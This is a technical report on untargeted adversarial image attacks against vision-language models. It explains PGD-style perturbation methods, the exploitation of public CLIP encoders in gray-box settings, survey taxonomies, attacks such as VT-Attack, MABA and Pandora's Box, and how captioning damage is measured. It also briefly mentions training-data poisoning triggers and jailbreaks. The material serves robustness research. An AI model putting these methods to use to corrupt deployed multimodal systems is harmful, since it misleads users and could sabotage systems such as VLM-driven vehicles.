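# Modality misalignment: untargeted attacks on the visual perception of multimodal models

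## How a multimodal model sees, and what an untargeted attack changes

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and generates text in reply. An adversarial attack on such a model alters the image so slightly that a person sees almost the same picture, but the model's reply no longer fits it. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong reply instead of aiming for a particular one. When Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, altered a photograph of grazing horses by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at any point, the model OpenFlamingo captioned it as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. The internal state behind such errors is called modality misalignment, where a modality is a kind of input, such as images or text. It means that the model's representation of the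 image no longer agrees with the image's content, or with the text that should match it.

Researchers first found the problem in image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images whose imperceptible changes flip the label, and reported that the same images often fool a second network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation and a fast way to produce them. Researchers then attacked captioning systems, mostly older designs that joined a convolutional image network to a recurrent text network, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023). The first tests on large generative models came in 2023. Zhao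 and colleagues ran targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen reply, against LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and others, and Schlarmann and Hein ran both targeted and untargeted attacks against OpenFlamingo. In the experiments of *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), targeted attacks on LLaVA with its original vision encoder still succeeded nearly every time.

### From pixels to an answer

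Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, write them as a chain of functions. For an image $x$ and a prompt $q$,

$$v = I(x), \qquad p = M(v), \qquad z = F(p, q).$$

Here $I$ is the vision encoder, $M$ the connector, $F$ the language model, $v$ the visual tokens and $z$ the answer.

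The encoder, usually a vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $(H/s)(W/s)$ patches of side $s$, and *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) uses this count for the number of tokens. For example, a 224×224-pixel image cut into patches 14 pixels wide gives a 16×16 grid, or 256 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through layers of attention, where each vector takes up information from the others. The output is a set of visual tokens, about one per patch, each describing its patch in the context of the whole image.

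A language model works on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for pieces of text, so the connector first has to convert the visual vectors into a form the language model can use. In the first version of LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the connector is a single matrix that multiplies each visual token to give a vector as long as a word embedding. In Qwen2.5-VL it is a small neural network, and according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the resulting vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. The language model then generates its answer one token at a time, attending to both the image vectors and the text. It has no other access to the image, so if the vectors describe a giraffe, only the prompt and the model's general knowledge can provide evidence that the image shows something else.

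The details differ between models. Gemma 3 takes an 896×896-pixel image, computes 4,096 patch vectors and averages them down to 256 before the connector, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). In Qwen3-VL, the connector merges each 2×2 block of patch vectors into one, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The model also feeds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so a disturbance in the image can reach the language model by several routes.

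A few newer designs drop the encoder and send the patches through one simple projection straight into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found these designs less efficient to train at every scale they measured. They extrapolate that the gap closes at around $10^{22}$ operations of training compute, about a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses. Closing it for captioning, the task most attack studies use, would take considerably more compute. The three-part picture fits most current models but may become less common.

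### What "alignment" means here

Developers rarely train the vision encoder from nothing. They usually take it from a CLIP-type model, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that learned together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ matched pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text,

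$$s_{ij} = \cos\big(f(x_i),\, g(y_j)\big),$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder. Training raises the $N$ similarities of the true pairs and lowers the $N^2 - N$ similarities of the mismatched ones. For image $i$ the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

with a learned scale $\tau$. A mirror-image term asks which image belongs to each text, and the two are averaged. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which sets each batch's true pairs against more than a billion false ones. The outcome is a shared embedding space in which a photograph of horses lies close to the sentence "a herd of horses" and far from sentences about giraffes.

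Throughout this report, "alignment" means agreement between the representations of an image and of a text. Value alignment, the agreement of an AI system's behaviour with human intentions, is a separate matter, although the literature uses the same word for both. Liu and colleagues, for example, write in the same paper of assistants "aligned with human intent" and of image features aligned with word embeddings. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use "modality alignment" for the mapping of different inputs into a shared space, and count its failure among three families of threat. A well-behaved model can still suffer this failure. The attacker has no refusal to get around, since the question may be as innocent as "what is in this picture?".

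CLIP-type training supplies only part of the agreement, and the connector has to learn the rest, often in a training stage of its own. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix between them, on 595,000 image-text pairs. The Qwen team did the same on a far larger scale, with about 67 billion tokens, in a stage they named "Vision-Language Alignment". Starting from an encoder already trained with text evidently helps. When the developers of STEP3-VL tried DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone, the combined model learned slowly. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) treats language alignment in the encoder as a prerequisite for efficient training.

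CLIP compares a text with a single summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA's language model receives the grid of patch vectors. An attacker can therefore try to disrupt either the patch vectors or the match between the summary vector and the caption, and damaging one won't necessarily damage the other equally.

### What counts as a wrong answer

Let $x$ be the clean image, with each pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be a text that describes it correctly. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, define a successful untargeted attack on a model $V$ as a perturbation $\delta$ such that

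$$V(x + \delta,\, q) \not\sim y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

The sign $\sim$ means "is consistent in meaning with", and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the most that any single pixel value may change. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 1/255 allows a change of one level and a budget of 8/255 allows eight, which could move a value at level 120 to anywhere from 112 to 128. Schlarmann and Hein used 1/255 and 4/255, and Wang and colleagues used 8/255. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, and usually nearly all of them do.

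For a classifier the first condition is easy to check, because there is one right label and any other label is an error. Captions are harder to check because a picture has no single right description. Li, Yang and colleagues give the example of an image with the reference caption "A black bird is eating an apple in a pot of dirt". After one attack, the model described a black bird pecking at a piece of food in a bowl. Much of the wording changed, but the caption was still roughly true. Another attack clearly succeeded, because the model described a person in a boat with a large crocodile on top. Many captions fall between these two, such as those that get the bird right and the bowl wrong, or the animal right and the number of animals wrong.

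Comparing the new answer with the model's own earlier answer is also an unreliable test of whether an attack succeeded. Wang and colleagues state the condition as $\hat z \neq z$, where $z$ is the answer to the clean image and $\hat z$ the answer to the altered one. Taken literally, this counts a harmless paraphrase as a success, so they add that the new answer must be incorrect or unreasonable. The reference text can be doubtful too. VizWiz, a set of visual questions, has ten human answers for each image, and Schlarmann and Hein found that one of the ten was often "unanswerable" while others were accurate. They sampled one of the accurate answers as the reference unless more than half the annotators had answered "unanswerable".

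### Finding the perturbation

An attacker who wants to compute $\delta$ needs something smoother than a verdict of right or wrong. Schlarmann and Hein used the model's own probabilities. If the reference caption consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss

$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, x,\, q)$$

is small when the model finds that caption likely and large when it does not. An untargeted attack looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that makes this loss as large as possible.

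The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the benchmark for classifiers. It starts from the image, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The method keeps only the sign, moves each value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up; formally it is descent on the negative loss.)

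For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true caption $y$ with the desired one, $\hat y$, and changes the plus before $\alpha$ to a minus, since the aim is now to make that caption likely. The direction also reverses in a shared embedding space, where an untargeted attack lowers the cosine similarity between the image and its true caption, and a targeted attack raises the similarity with a false one.

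Untargeted and targeted attacks differ greatly in difficulty. Schlarmann and Hein ran both on 100 images with a budget of 1/255, using a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They measured the untargeted attack by CIDEr, which scores how much a caption's wording overlaps with human captions, and the targeted attack by how often the exact target text appeared in the output.

| Iterations | Untargeted: CIDEr (lower is worse for the model) | Targeted: success rate |
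|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

On a larger sample of 1,000 clean images, the same model scored 84.01, and human captions shuffled among the wrong images scored about 3. Ten iterations of the untargeted attack therefore roughly halved the model's score, and no targeted attack had worked by that point. The table overstates this gap, because a targeted attack counts as a success only if the model reproduces a sentence exactly, while a partial loss of overlap with the correct captions counts for an untargeted one. It still makes sense that the untargeted attack is easier, since it only has to move the model away from the correct captions and doesn't have to reach a particular sentence.

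The loss only rewards moving away from one correct caption, so a model could satisfy it by switching to a synonym. But the captions that Schlarmann and Hein print often change much more than that. Elephants in a line become a kitten, and a plane taking off becomes an actor watching the Super Bowl. Li, Yang and colleagues still consider conventional untargeted objectives often ineffective because a synonym can satisfy them, and argue for objectives that attack the meaning of the image more directly.

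Confidence in PGD rests on experiments with small classifiers. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Applying this conjecture to vision-language models is still an extrapolation, so a failed PGD attack is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a successful attack is that it is unsafe.

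### What the attacker knows

PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires access to the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole victim model. Schlarmann and Hein had this knowledge of OpenFlamingo because its weights are public, so they could backpropagate the loss through the language model, connector and encoder to the pixels.

In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows part of the model, often the vision encoder. Wang and colleagues classify their method as gray-box. The encoder is often easy to get, since LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and OpenFlamingo all use OpenAI's public CLIP encoder. LLaVA's developers kept the encoder's weights frozen during training, so anyone who downloads CLIP has an exact copy of LLaVA's vision encoder. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL's encoder further along with the rest of the model, so its weights no longer match those of the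 public encoder they started from.

"Black-box" covers two different situations. Zhao and colleagues let the attacker send images to the victim model and read its replies. The attacker can then estimate a gradient without seeing any weights, by adding many small random changes to an image and recording how the reply shifts. Li, Yang and colleagues did not let the attacker query the victim. Their attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a public CLIP-type model, and only then gives the image to the victim. Any effect on the victim is called transfer, and according to Zhao and colleagues it depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

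### Why so small a change is enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the score $w \cdot x$ by $w \cdot \delta$. If every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, every term in the sum is positive, and for $n$ inputs with average weight size $m$ the shift is $\varepsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only $\varepsilon$.

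The following figures are illustrative and describe no real model. An image of 224×224 pixels with three colour channels has $n = 150{,}528$ values. Let the average weight size be 0.001 and the budget 8/255. The aligned perturbation then shifts the score by

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 4.7.$$

Now give every value a change of the same size with a random sign. The contributions mostly cancel. Their average is zero, and their typical size (one standard deviation) grows only with the square root of $n$:

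$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.012.$$

That figure assumes weights of equal size, and unequal weights would raise it somewhat. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a horse. The aligned perturbation divides those odds by about 110, enough to turn 50 to 1 in favour into 2 to 1 against, while the random one typically changes them by about one per cent. For random signs to match the aligned shift, each value would have to move by about twelve times the brightness range. This is why random noise within the budget is harmless, and Wang and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on real vision-language models.

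The linear account is incomplete because real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's central assumption on trained classifiers and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The gap between chosen and random directions does not depend on strict linearity, though. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if the boundary between two classes curves only gently, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the classification, where $d$ is the number of input values. For the image above, that factor is 388. They also showed that an attacker who can choose the best direction from a random hundredth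 of all possible directions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum.

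## How the attacks are classified

Two surveys from 2026 classify attacks on multimodal models. Li, Zhao and colleagues group threats by the step at which the combination of image and text breaks down, while Jain, Arık and Thakur, in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, group attacks by what the attacker wants. Both schemes include untargeted attacks on perception, but neither distinguishes these attacks very well from one another, and some of the placements are doubtful.

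### Grouping by where the model fails

Li, Zhao and colleagues derive three classes of threat from two operations, alignment and fusion. Fusion combines the aligned inputs so that the model can reason over them together.

In compromised modality integration, the problem starts in one input, usually the image, and spreads when the model combines that input with the others. One example is an image perturbed so that the model delays ending its answer. In modality misalignment, the attacker manipulates the embeddings so that the representations of image and text no longer match. In fused safety risks, each input is harmless alone, and the harm appears only when the inputs are combined. For example, an attacker can tamper with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when a certain visual pattern and a certain piece of text occur together.

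Misalignment has three types. In untargeted misalignment, the embedding of the perturbed input moves away from the embeddings of the clean inputs. In targeted misalignment, the attacker makes that embedding imitate a chosen one. Misalignment can also arise naturally, without an attacker. The survey describes the targeted case as mimicking "harmful representations", which is narrower than its own examples. These include targeted attacks by Zhao and colleagues, who aimed at captions of their choice, and a false caption need not be harmful in itself.

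The survey's table of representative studies lists nine studies of targeted misalignment and three of untargeted misalignment: VT-Attack, TMM and Pandora's Box. However, Pandora's Box describes its own attack as targeted.

### Grouping by what the attacker wants

Jain and colleagues sort attacks into four families. Integrity attacks make the model's output incorrect or unreliable, safety attacks get it to produce forbidden content, control attacks make it follow the attacker's instructions, and poisoning attacks corrupt it during training. An attack that makes a model misdescribe a photograph is an integrity attack, because the prompt is harmless and the reply breaks no content rule.

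They then divide integrity attacks by technique. Signal perturbations, such as VT-Attack, are small continuous changes, usually computed separately for each input. Discrete triggers, such as Pandora's Box, are reusable objects like a patch that the attacker can paste onto many images. Representation and fusion exploits act on the joint embeddings or on the attention between image and text. They classify the attacker's knowledge of the model separately, across all four families. Of the 65 studies they characterise in full, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, and the other 9 mix several levels.

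This scheme separates attacks that use nearly the same perturbation for different purposes, such as a wrong caption and a forbidden instruction. But it has no category for untargeted attacks. Jain and colleagues give separate formulas for untargeted and targeted attacks in their background section, but their integrity family includes both "incorrect descriptions" and outputs that the attacker has steered. Their count of 20 integrity studies therefore doesn't show how many are untargeted.

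They also acknowledge that real attacks can have several goals at once. For example, a perturbation that corrupts perception may also help an attacker get past a safety rule. They therefore classify each study by its main goal, except for one, which they count in two families.

### Misalignment without an attacker

In natural misalignment, the model misreads an unaltered image because training did not fully align its image and text representations. It may then hallucinate, describing something that is not in the image. Li, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model that matches the visual features of a medical scan to the wrong clinical concept and writes a convincing but false report. They also note that connectors that extract visual information through a set of queries, such as those in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, fail when the queries miss an important detail.

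In the notation used earlier, natural misalignment means that $V(x, q) \not\sim y$ already holds for the clean image. For an attack to be the cause of an error, two conditions are needed:

$$V(x, q) \sim y \qquad \text{and} \qquad V(x + \delta,\, q) \not\sim y.$$

Li, Yang and colleagues' definition contains only the second condition, so a picture the model had already misread would count as a success. They do report results on clean images, so the model's existing errors can be separated from those the attack caused. On a set of visual questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 81.04% on clean images and 52.37% after their attack, MABA (Modality Alignment Breaking Attack). The attack therefore accounts for a drop of about 29 points. The model had already lost about 19 points on the clean images, though some of that loss must reflect disagreement among the ten human annotators, since an answer earns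 full marks only if at least three of them gave it.

Hallucinations can also fall under categories other than misalignment. Li, Zhao and colleagues put some cases under compromised integration, such as when a low-resolution image hides a small object, and others under fused risks, such as when a language model's learned priors override weak visual evidence. Attackers can also cause hallucinations on purpose. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by exploiting attention sinks, tokens that draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention. Since hallucinations occur with or without an attacker, a false description alone isn't evidence of an attack. Jain and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding failures that involve no adversary.

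### Attacks that fit two classes

Li, Zhao and colleagues discuss VT-Attack (Visual Tokens Attack) and TMM under both compromised integration and untargeted misalignment. VT-Attack, which Wang and colleagues tested on LLaVA and other models, fits both categories because of its loss. Two parts of the loss compare the attacked image with the clean one and push the visual tokens away from their clean values and groupings. A third part lowers the match between the whole image and its caption.

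These really are different quantities, as a small calculation shows. Let $f$ be the vector of the clean image, $g$ that of the caption and $f'$ that of the perturbed image, all of length 1. Suppose that $\cos(f, g) = 0.3$ and that the perturbation happens to produce

$$f' = 0.6\,g - f.$$

This vector also has length 1, and $\cos(f', g) = 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$, as before. But $\cos(f', f) = 0.6 \times 0.3 - 1 = -0.82$, so the image vector now points almost the opposite way. An attacker can therefore move the image representation a long way without lowering its similarity to the correct text. A real attack is unlikely to produce this exact vector, though, and the new vector might well match some false caption better than the true one.

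Every image-only attack that causes misalignment also counts as compromised integration. When the caption is fixed, its similarity to the image can fall only if the image vector moves, and disturbing the image's own representation is enough to qualify as compromised integration. The two classes overlap because compromised integration is defined by where the disturbance enters, while misalignment is defined by the relationship it breaks.

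TMM is hard to classify for a different reason. Li, Zhao and colleagues first describe it as increasing the distance between clean and perturbed images, and later as suppressing the features that keep image and text consistent. *TAME* (2026), a paper on defending CLIP-type models, lists it among attacks that exploit the image and text encoders together. But the survey defines untargeted misalignment as divergence from the clean modalities, and if the attacker has altered the text too, there is no clean modality left. The definition would have to compare the two perturbed embeddings with each other.

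The survey cites Schlarmann and Hein under compromised integration for making a model produce text that the attacker specified, but it does not mention their untargeted attack, which raised the loss on the correct caption. Schlarmann and Hein measure that attack's success at the model's output, whereas the survey defines untargeted misalignment through embeddings.

### "Unknown" as a target

The placement of Pandora's Box looks like a plain mistake. According to Li, Zhao and colleagues, it produces a patch by minimising the similarity between visual and textual embeddings. But Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box*, compare two texts, the model's reply $y$ and a target $y'$ that the attacker has chosen. With $h$ as a text encoder, their attack minimises

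$$1 - \cos\big(h(y),\, h(y')\big),$$

averaged over many images and tasks. The attacker never sees a visual embedding, and the similarity goes up. Liu, Yang and colleagues call the attack "targeted" and write that the model should produce text of the attacker's choosing. One sentence in their introduction does have the direction backwards, since it speaks of favouring changes that increase the distance from the target, but the equations are clear.

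Most of their experiments used the single word "Unknown" as the target, which helps explain the confusion. A target text is usually a false claim about the picture, but "Unknown" makes no claim about it and would be a poor answer to almost any question about a clear photograph. If a user asks what animals are in the field and the model replies "Unknown", that reply would also satisfy an untargeted attacker.

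The two aims still differ when the model gives a wrong answer other than "Unknown". If the patch makes it describe horses as a giraffe, the attack is a complete success for an untargeted attacker but a failure for Liu, Yang and colleagues, because the reply is no closer in meaning to "Unknown" than a correct one would be. The aims also differ when the picture is too blurred to show anything. A model that replies "Unknown" is then correct, so only the targeted attacker has succeeded.

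Other targets made the attack less like an untargeted one. On LLaVA, with images generated by DALL-E 3, the similarity between reply and target averaged 0.837 for "Unknown", 0.844 for "I cannot answer" and 0.842 for "I am sorry", but 0.716 for "I hate people". Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that a sentence expressing uncertainty is a reasonable output for the model, which would make it easier to elicit. That seems right, although scores for different target texts are only roughly comparable. Even replies to clean images had a similarity of 0.459 to "Unknown", so the baseline is not zero.

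A non-answer may also do less harm than a typical untargeted error, because the user can see that the model has failed. A fluent caption that wrongly describes a giraffe has no such obvious sign of failure. Pandora's Box is therefore a targeted attack in its optimisation and success criterion, but its effect is closer to disabling the model.

### What the choice of target changes

An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct text, while a targeted attack lowers the loss on a chosen text. Only the targeted attack has a specific output to reach, and progress towards it is easy to recognise.

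An untargeted attacker still has to choose what to move the image away from, and the choice affects which questions the model gets wrong. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) computed perturbations against the label "a photo of" followed by the name of the main object. LLaVA's general descriptions of the attacked images were completely wrong, but it could still answer most questions about other aspects of the images. An attack can therefore be aimed at one object and still count as untargeted, because the attacker accepts any wrong answer.

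Which attack looks stronger depends on the success criterion. Li, Yang and colleagues compared MABA with three targeted attacks, which each pull the image towards a target, and scored all four by the untargeted criterion. GPT-4o rated how closely each caption matched the reference captions in meaning, here on a scale of 0 to 100. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the rating was 80.47 on clean images. The targeted attacks AttackVLM, AnyAttack and FOA lowered it to 62.26, 55.47 and 47.20, and MABA lowered it the most, to 26.88. The ratings don't measure how close the targeted attacks came to their own targets. An attack could come close to its target and still lower the rating only slightly if the target's meaning resembled that of the original image.

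Li, Yang and colleagues argue that fixing a target limits an attack's strength by restricting the direction of the search. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because MABA also differs from the attacks it is compared with in the parts of the model it disrupts and the image variations it uses during optimisation.

Targeted and untargeted attacks also do different kinds of harm. A targeted attacker chooses what falsehood the model will state, which suits fraud or defamation. Jailbreaks are also targeted, because the attacker wants content that the model should refuse to produce. An untargeted attacker doesn't choose the output and only makes the system unreliable, which may be enough for sabotage. For example, an attacker who only wants to stop a vehicle doesn't need to choose which error it makes. Li, Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversarial images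 cut the route completion rate of vehicles driven by a vision-language model by 61.11%.

### Four practical axes

Four properties distinguish the untargeted attacks from one another more usefully than the survey classes do.

One way to classify the attacks is by the component attacked. All the image attacks described here change pixels, so the component is the part of the model where the attacker measures the damage. VT-Attack measures it in the visual tokens and the image-text match, MABA in the encoder's internal features and a stand-in for the connector, and Schlarmann and Hein in the probability of the output text. Audio attacks can be classified the same way. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues) tests untargeted audio attacks on models that take audio, video and text. Its six objectives apply to different stages of the model, including the audio encoder, the attention between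 modalities, the hidden states and the output probabilities.

Attacks are also classified by the attacker's access to the model, but these labels are unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to send queries, and call an attacker who can also read the model's raw output scores gray-box. Liu, Yang and colleagues apply the black-box label to earlier attacks that use these scores or a surrogate model, and present their own setting as stricter because the attacker sees only the text of the reply. MABA and Pandora's Box are both black-box attacks, but MABA relies only on a surrogate, whereas Pandora's Box needs no surrogate vision encoder and can query the victim up to 70,000 times. The survey's table lists VT-Attack, but not Pandora's Box, as working with less than full access, even though the attacker in Pandora's Box knows less about the model.

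Some attacks alter the text as well as the image. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2022) introduced Co-Attack, which replaces words in the text and uses the result to guide the changes to the image. *VLATTACK* (2023) also perturbs both inputs. Experiments in *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) showed that attacks on both inputs transferred to other models better than attacks on either one alone, but still lost much of their strength. *MAA* (2025) concentrates on the image and aims to improve transfer by changing fine detail.

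Whether an attacker can alter the text depends on the setting. In image-text retrieval, where a model matches pictures with captions, the attacker may supply both. In a conversation, the user types the question, and an attacker who has only planted an image on a web page can't edit it. Changing the text can also change the correct answer, which makes success harder to judge. This axis concerns only text that the victim model receives. VT-Attack and MABA both use a caption to compute the perturbation, but they don't change the user's question.

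Finally, a perturbation may be designed for a single image or for many. Most of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation takes more computation to find but can be reused, which matters to an attacker who can't run an optimisation for every image the victim will see. Pandora's Box uses one patch for all images and tasks. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) extends the idea to reusable perturbations for both images and text.

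The main attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | Aim | Where the attacker measures the damage | Access | Text altered? | One perturbation serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted attack | Untargeted | Output probabilities | White-box | No | One image |
| Co-Attack | Untargeted | Image-text match | White-box | Yes | One image |
| TMM | Untargeted | Image-text match | Surrogate | Yes | One image |
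| VT-Attack | Untargeted | Visual tokens and image-text match | Gray-box: vision encoder | No | One image |
| MABA | Untargeted | Encoder features and stand-in connector | Surrogate, no queries | No | One image |
| Pandora's Box | Targeted, often at "Unknown" | Text of the reply | Queries only | No | Many images |

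## How the damage is measured

Because a picture has no single right description, researchers measure the damage from untargeted attacks indirectly, with measures such as similarity scores, word overlap, evaluations by other models and question-answering accuracy. The same attack can look severe by one of these measures and mild by another.

### CLIP score

The CLIP score is the similarity that a CLIP-type model assigns to an image and a text. In attack studies, the image is the clean one and the text is the caption that the victim wrote for the attacked version. The scoring model never receives the attacked image, so the perturbation can't mislead it directly. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed the score as a way to grade captions without human references. With $v$ and $c$ as the vectors of the image and the caption, they defined it as

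$$2.5 \times \max\big(\cos(c, v),\, 0\big).$$

The factor of 2.5 stretches the scale, because the observed cosines ran only from about 0 to 0.4. Attack studies often omit this factor. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports values around 0.3 for correct captions, and Wang and colleagues report values around 32, which look like cosines multiplied by 100.

The score is good at ranking captions of the same picture. Hessel and colleagues paired true captions with copies in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and the true caption scored higher in 87.2% of pairs. But attack studies usually report the average score, which a wrong detail barely changes. The captions in *FINEMATCH* (2024), a dataset of captions with details that don't match the image, still score between 0.30 and 0.35 on average.

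The CLIP similarity score doesn't fall to zero when a caption has nothing to do with the image. When Zhang and colleagues ran VT-Attack against OpenFlamingo, a model judge rejected 99.8% of the resulting captions, but their average similarity to the clean images across five CLIP encoders fell only from 0.319 to 0.192. About 0.19 is therefore a reasonable baseline for a caption that doesn't describe its image, and a 40% fall in the score can mean almost total failure. The baseline is rough because some rejected captions may still have named an object in the picture, while the attack may have pushed others below the score of a random caption. Pairing each image with captions written for other images, as *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning* (2025) did as a control, would give a cleaner baseline.

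The baseline also depends heavily on the encoder. The same rejected captions averaged 0.117 with the encoder ViT-L/14 and 0.357 with RN-101. Correct captions from the same model averaged 0.243 with a third encoder, RN-50, so wrong captions scored with one encoder can score higher than correct captions scored with another. ViT-L/14, which showed the largest fall, was also the surrogate for the attack. An encoder not used in the attack is a safer choice for scoring it.

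Averages can also hide a lot of damage. On LLaVA, VT-Attack lowered the average similarity by less than 4%, from 0.315 to 0.303, but the judge rejected 46% of the captions. If the rejected captions had been as unrelated to their images as OpenFlamingo's, the average would have fallen to about 0.26. Most of the rejected captions probably got part of the image right, unless the judge was too strict.

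### Overlap with human captions

Older measures compare the new caption with captions that people wrote for the same image. BLEU counts how many of the new caption's words and word sequences also occur in the human captions, and BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four words. CIDEr also compares word sequences, but it reduces words to their stems and gives rare sequences more weight, so matching "giraffe" counts more than matching "a". SPICE parses the captions into objects, attributes and relations, and compares those.

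None of the three metrics uses the image, so they depend on the reference captions to cover what a correct caption might say. In the swapped-noun test, BLEU-4 scored the true caption higher in 66.5% of pairs with one reference and 82.6% with four. CIDEr did so in 82.5% and 90.6%. Hessel and colleagues found that CIDEr and SPICE matched expert ratings of a set of captions more closely than BLEU-4 did, and that the CLIP score matched them more closely still.

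Overlap also depends on style. Li, Yang and colleagues found that the targeted attack AttackVLM raised MiniCPM-o's CIDEr score from 47.61 to 57.81, while GPT-4o's rating of the same captions fell from 79.56 to 61.29 out of 100. A likely explanation is that the attacked captions were worded more like the references, even though they were less accurate. Style also affects comparisons between models on clean images. A version of BLIP-2 fine-tuned on the same caption dataset had a CIDEr score of 150.81, against 46.48 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although GPT-4o rated Qwen's captions slightly higher.

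### Judgement by a language model

That rating is GPTScore, whose original scale runs from 0 to 1. Li, Yang and colleagues' prompt weights the main objects at 40%, actions and relationships at 30%, attributes such as colour and number at 20%, and fluency at 10%. The judge may also add up to 0.1 for an especially faithful caption or deduct up to 0.1 for a serious error.

Under the prompt, matching any one reference is also sufficient, and extra objects are acceptable. This makes sense for ordinary captioning, because people leave things out of their captions. In an attack study, though, an extra object may be an error that the attack caused, and GPT-4o can't check this because it receives only the texts.

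An average GPTScore of 0.5 could mean that every caption was half right, or that half were entirely right and half entirely wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore also report four bands, which they call Semantic Deviation (SD). Averaging their results over seven models gives the following shares.

| Band | GPTScore | Meaning of the caption | Clean images | After MABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD@1 | 0.75 to 1.00 | Well preserved | 71.9% | 15.0% |
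| SD@2 | 0.50 to 0.75 | Partly degraded or vague | 22.1% | 17.4% |
| SD@3 | 0.25 to 0.50 | Drifted or broken | 5.4% | 22.2% |
| SD@4 | 0 to 0.25 | Severely distorted | 0.5% | 45.4% |

After MABA, 67.6% of captions fall into the two lowest bands by this calculation, although the paper's text gives the average as 55.30%. Li, Yang and colleagues treat SD@2 as the acceptable limit because, they say, over 95% of clean images fall into the top two bands. That holds for five of the seven models. For MiniGPT-4 the share is only 81%, so nearly a fifth of its captions would count as failures before any attack.

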